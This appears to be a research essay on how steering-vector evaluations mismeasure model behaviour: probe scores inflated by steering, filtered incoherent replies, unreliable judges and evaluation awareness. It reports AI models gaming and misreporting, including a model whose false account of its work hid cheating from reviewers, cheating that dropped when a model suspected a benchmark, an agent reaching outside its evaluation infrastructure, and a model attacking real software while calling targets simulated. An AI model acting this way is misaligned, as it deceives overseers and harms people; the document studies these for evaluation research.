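A test at coefficient 2 is only as reliable as the instrument that scores the model's outputs, usually a judge model, a reward model, a keyword search or a classifier that reads activations. Developers fit or check all of these on fairly ordinary material. If an extrapolated model produces something stranger, the instrument can be outside the range it was fitted or checked on too. The response curve may then bend when the behaviour hasn't changed, or stay flat when it has.

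### Probes that detect the push

A linear probe is a classifier that estimates from an activation $h$ whether a trait is present. Researchers fit a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ to labelled activations, and the probe's log-odds for the trait are $w \cdot h + b$. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, so the log-odds become

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha\, w \cdot v.$$

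The last term doesn't depend on the prompt or on anything the model does afterwards. If the probe starts at 12% and $w \cdot v$ is 0.5, its score reaches 50% at α = 4, 88% at α = 8 and 98% at α = 12, even if the model's reply is identical each time.

The dot product $w \cdot v$ is almost certain to be positive. When $v$ is the average activation with the trait minus the average without it, $w \cdot v$ equals the probe's average log-odds on the first set minus its average on the second. Any probe that gives the trait set higher log-odds on average will therefore also score steered activations higher than unsteered ones.

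Steering can raise a probe's score without changing behaviour, because later layers may not use everything the probe reads. Grant and colleagues call the directions that can be added to an activation without changing the output the behavioural null-space. Suppose activations with the trait average (1, 1), those without it average (0, 0), and later layers use only the first entry. A probe with log-odds $4h_1 + 4h_2 - 4$ separates the two sets well. Steering (0, 0) along the second entry alone raises the probe's score from 2% to 50% at strength α = 1 and 98% at α = 2, without changing the output. In another of their examples, later layers use only the sign of a value. Once steering has flipped the sign, steering more strongly keeps raising the probe's score but has no further effect on behaviour.

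*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) reported probe scores alongside two other measures. It used two chat models with up to 4 billion weights to compare ordinary steering vectors with a method that follows a curved path fitted to the activations. For traits such as rudeness, a judge model scored the text from 0 to 100. For dispositions such as power-seeking, the paper reported the probability that the chat model would choose the matching answer to a two-option question. The probes were linear classifiers trained on activations from the paper's datasets and applied at the last token of each steered response.

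They steered at layer 10 in one model and layer 22 in the other but read the classifier at the last layer, so the algebra is only approximate. The added vector is still in the sum at the last layer, but it has also changed what the layers in between add. The change in log-odds is roughly $\alpha\, w \cdot v$ plus $w$ times the change in what those layers add, and only the second part reflects how the model responded.

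Raval and colleagues found that the classifier scores behaved similarly to the judge's scores. This is some reassurance for traits that are plainly visible in text, like rudeness, but less for dispositions. In Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary vectors raised the probability of the matching answer by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points across four dispositions, while the curved method raised it by 6.7 to 93.4 points. A probe's score at the steered layer would have risen under the ordinary vectors too, so anyone relying on it could have missed how little the answer probabilities changed.

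There are two simple repairs. The first is to subtract $\alpha\, w \cdot v$ from the log-odds, which removes the direct effect of steering at the steered layer and most of it at later layers. The second is to give the finished reply to the unsteered model and apply the probe there, so the trait has to be in the text to affect the score. The second seems better to me only because it needs no approximation, and it still fails if the text is unlike anything in the probe's training data.

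Comparing the steering vector with random ones doesn't expose the problem, because the steering vector can easily pass that comparison without changing any of the model's replies. In a model with 4,096 activation entries, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with the probe. A steering vector with a similarity of 0.5 would move the probe's reading about 32 times as far as a typical random vector of the same length.

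### Dropping incoherent replies

Evaluators often discard incoherent text before scoring, since asking whether gibberish is harmful makes little sense. The resulting rate describes only the coherent replies. If the company generates 1,000 replies from the polite model at each of two coefficients, and 80% of those at coefficient 3 are incoherent, the rate at coefficient 3 describes only 200 replies.

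| | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies generated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incoherent, dropped | 0 | 800 |
| Coherent replies that promise a forbidden refund | 20 | 10 |
| Rate among coherent replies | 2% | 5% |
| Rate among all replies | 2% | 1% |

Forbidden promises have become more common by one measure and rarer by the other, and both measures are correct. Neither includes promises in the incoherent replies, which were dropped. If every dropped reply contained a promise that a customer could find, the rate at coefficient 3 would be 81%.

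The filter also changes the mix of emails behind the reported rate. Suppose half the emails are routine and half threaten to sue, and at coefficient 3 the model writes coherent replies to 38% of the routine emails and 2% of the threats. The 200 replies that pass the filter include 190 to routine emails and 10 to threats. If all 10 forbidden promises are in replies to threats, the model makes one every time it answers a threat coherently. A company that regenerated each reply until it was coherent would then promise a refund to half its customers, ten times the reported rate of 5%.

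Comparing the same emails at both settings helps separate the two effects. If the model at coefficient 1 had also promised refunds in reply to those 10 threats and to none of the 190 routine emails, the rate on these 200 emails would be 5% at both coefficients. The apparent rise from 2% would come entirely from the filter.

Leaving out a whole condition has a similar effect. Kelkar and colleagues omitted the pacifist vector on Qwen from their main figure because the model had broken down at that strength. They explain this in the caption, but a reader who skips it sees only the vectors that left the model working. Fan and colleagues' steerability study avoided the problem by putting over-steered responses in a separate category.

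### Judges on strange text

Judges can be wrong about text they do score. Some steering experiments counted gibberish full of happy words as joyful, and a keyword search for refusals agreed with a separate judge only half the time at a steering strength of 20. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments is itself a stand-in for people. About half of ExPO's raw gain with a GPT-4 judge came from longer responses.

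If a fraction $p$ of replies really are bad, and the judge catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the reported rate is

$$ps + (1-p)f.$$

Suppose 1% of replies promise a forbidden refund at both coefficient 1 and coefficient 3. At coefficient 1, the judge catches 90% of these replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, so it flags about 1.4% of all replies. At coefficient 3, the replies ramble, and the judge still catches 90% but wrongly flags 5% of the others, so it flags about 5.9% overall. A developer who solved the formula for $p$ with the error rates from coefficient 1 would estimate 6%, six times the true rate, so developers have to measure the error rates at the setting they are testing.

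A score can also reach the top of its scale. In *Curveball Steering*, the judge's scores for rudeness and sadness in Phi-3.5-mini rose by 100 points out of 100 under the curved method. Stronger steering could not have raised them further, whatever it did to the text.

People can check the judge at the extreme settings by reading some of the outputs themselves. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 replies as bad. Reviewers read all 200 and confirm 150, then read 300 of the 9,800 unflagged replies, chosen at random, and find 3 more bad ones. At that rate, about 98 of the unflagged replies are bad, which brings the estimated total to 248, or 2.5%. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on only 3 bad replies in the random sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 4.3%. It is still far more informative than the judge's 2% alone, because the judge's output doesn't show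 how many bad replies it missed.

Reviewers should see replies from several settings in random order, without being told the coefficient. They can still partly guess the setting from gibberish, so it also helps to ask a narrow question, such as whether the reply promises a refund, and to allow "can't tell" as an answer. High agreement between a judge and a reviewer can mislead when the behaviour is rare. If each flags 10 replies out of 1,000 and they never flag the same one, they still agree on 98% of replies.

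Human reviewers can also be wrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that an automated grader had flagged as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model. Based on the model's own account of its work, the flags seemed to be false alarms. Closer inspection showed that the account was false. Its numbers differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did. A reviewer who had read only the model's account would have rejected a correct verdict.

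### Known answers and unrelated measures

Evaluators can test the instrument on cases where they already know the answer. For the refund judge, they could take rambling replies from coefficient 3, insert a forbidden promise into half of them, and count how many the judge detects. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did something similar with a monitor for detecting cheating in its evaluations. Staff compared the monitor's results with cheating attempts they had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed, and described its counts as lower bounds. Their estimate of missed attempts is probably too low if the attempts people notice are also easier for a monitor to detect.

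An impossible task is another kind of known-answer test, because a model that doesn't cheat will score zero. UK AISI ran one by accident when it misconfigured a cybersecurity evaluation. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

Known answers can also show whether steering has damaged something besides the target. Kelkar and colleagues tested whether a vector that reduces agreement with the user also makes a model deny plain facts, by giving Qwen eight true and eight false claims under nine conditions. Qwen gave the correct fact for all 16 claims when unsteered, and again with the sceptic vector and with the judge vector. With the devil's-advocate vector, three cases remained unresolved. Sixteen correct answers out of 16 rule out only error rates above about 17%,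 at 95% confidence. The grader was also an AI reviewer that knew which vector had produced each answer.

Several measures are more convincing than one if they fail for different reasons. Two judges from the same family may both favour long answers, and a probe and a steering vector built from the same data agree by construction. In Kelkar and colleagues' experiment on Gemma, two measures gave different results. When asked to evaluate an empiricist's position, the unsteered model flattered the user and agreed. With the sceptic vector, it wrote "I must respectfully disagree", but when it had to choose between two answers, it chose the same one as it had without the vector.

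On Kelkar and colleagues' benchmark, a broken model can also get the same score as one that ignores the user's opinion. Each question appeared with its two answers in both orders, because Gemma favoured option A 93% of the time. A model that always chose A would therefore agree with the user in exactly 50% of cases, as would a model that ignored the user's opinion. The sceptic vector cut Gemma's agreement rate from 59.7% to about 50%, which alone fits either case. Kelkar and colleagues therefore treated a rate near 50% as a possible sign of breakdown and also checked the difference in log-probability between the two answers. The sceptic vector shifted that difference much more than random vectors did, and the sampled text was fluent, so breakdown is an unlikely explanation for Gemma's lower rate.

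### Models that recognise a test

All of these checks depend on the model behaving in a test as it would in use. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, which doesn't mean it acted on that possibility. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports a figure of 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This counts only cases in which a judge model, working from an investigation of the model's internal states, connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema objects that the company's system card gives little information about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

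Peralice measured such an effect in one environment, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with unplanned exploitable flaws, despite a cheating rate near zero in most of the planted environments. Its good scores in those environments may therefore be due more to the environments than to the model.

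Extrapolation can change how often a model recognises a test, which can distort comparisons between coefficients. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% otherwise. If it suspects a test 90% of the time at coefficient 1 and 30% of the time at coefficient 2, the measured rates are 1.9% and 7.3%, although its behaviour in real use is the same. The error can also hide a real change: if coefficient 2 doubled misbehaviour in real use to 20% but raised suspicion during tests to 99%, the measured rate would fall from 1.9% to 1.2%.

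A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated work as a research assistant at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. Because silence doesn't show that a model is unaware, they examined the models' ability to distinguish evaluations from real use separately from their tendency to do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and Apollo Research (2026) adds that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness. Reading a model's reasoning is also reliable only within a limited range. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are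 weakening, some faster than they expected.

Test awareness weakens good results as evidence much more than bad ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a cybersecurity evaluation. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. That seems right, since a model that uses invalid reasoning to conclude that a real target is fake is dangerous in real use too.

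### Steering away test awareness

Researchers can use steering to estimate how a model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. They build a difference-of-means vector from prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use, then steer against it. If misbehaviour then rises from 1% to 6%, the model's suspicion of being tested may have been holding it back. But the test prompts may also have contained more harmful requests than the real-use prompts, in which case the vector includes some of the model's caution and steering removes that too. Or steering of this strength may weaken refusal whatever the vector's direction. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, random vectors raised compliance by 1 to 13 percentage points, a range that easily includes the 5-point rise in this example.

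Kelkar and colleagues tested the last explanation by steering each model with ten random vectors of equal length and recording the change in the log-probability gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers. On Gemma, the random vectors changed the gap by −0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the sceptic, judge and devil's-advocate vectors were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that average. On Qwen, the random vectors averaged −0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the same three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond it. A vector built to reduce agreement did no better against its own controls. So on Qwen, part of the effect may come from steering the model in any direction, as Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge.

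Ten controls are also too few for a formal test. A vector no different from the random ones would still rank first among the eleven with probability 1/11, or 9%. Lowering that to the usual 5% takes 19 controls, and lowering it to 1% takes 99. The controls also need to match the strength of the vectors being tested. In the test with 16 factual claims, the random vector was ten times as strong as the sceptic and judge vectors and produced repetitive non-answers, so it couldn't show what a random vector does at their strength.

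Vectors of equal length may not disturb the model equally. Ordinary activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a random vector mostly points in directions that have little effect. A fairer set of controls would also include vectors for unrelated concepts, such as cooking or formality, scaled to change the model's predictions on ordinary text by the same amount as the vector being tested.

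Even with good controls, the conclusions a result supports depend on which model people will use. If the company plans to deploy the steered model, the test should measure that model's behaviour. The result supports a claim about the unsteered model only if the steered activations also resemble ones that could occur without steering. Grant and colleagues note that some interpretability experiments multiply internal features by as much as 15. Less extreme interventions can also push activations outside their natural range. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though both coordinates came from real activations. A 6% rate after steering is therefore a reason to investigate further, but a poor estimate of the unsteered model's rate in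 real use.

If misbehaviour doesn't rise, the researcher still has to show that the steering removed the awareness. A probe for test awareness can't show this, because steering against a similar direction lowers its score by construction. Counting the model's remarks about tests is slightly better, but the vector may suppress the remarks without changing the behaviour. Peralice's added line allows a more direct check. Without steering, Fable 5.2 cheated 27 percentage points less often when the line was present. If steering removes the awareness, this gap should be much smaller, while a random vector of equal size should leave most of it. The steered model also has to solve the task at its usual rate, since a model that no longer understands the line would show no gap either.
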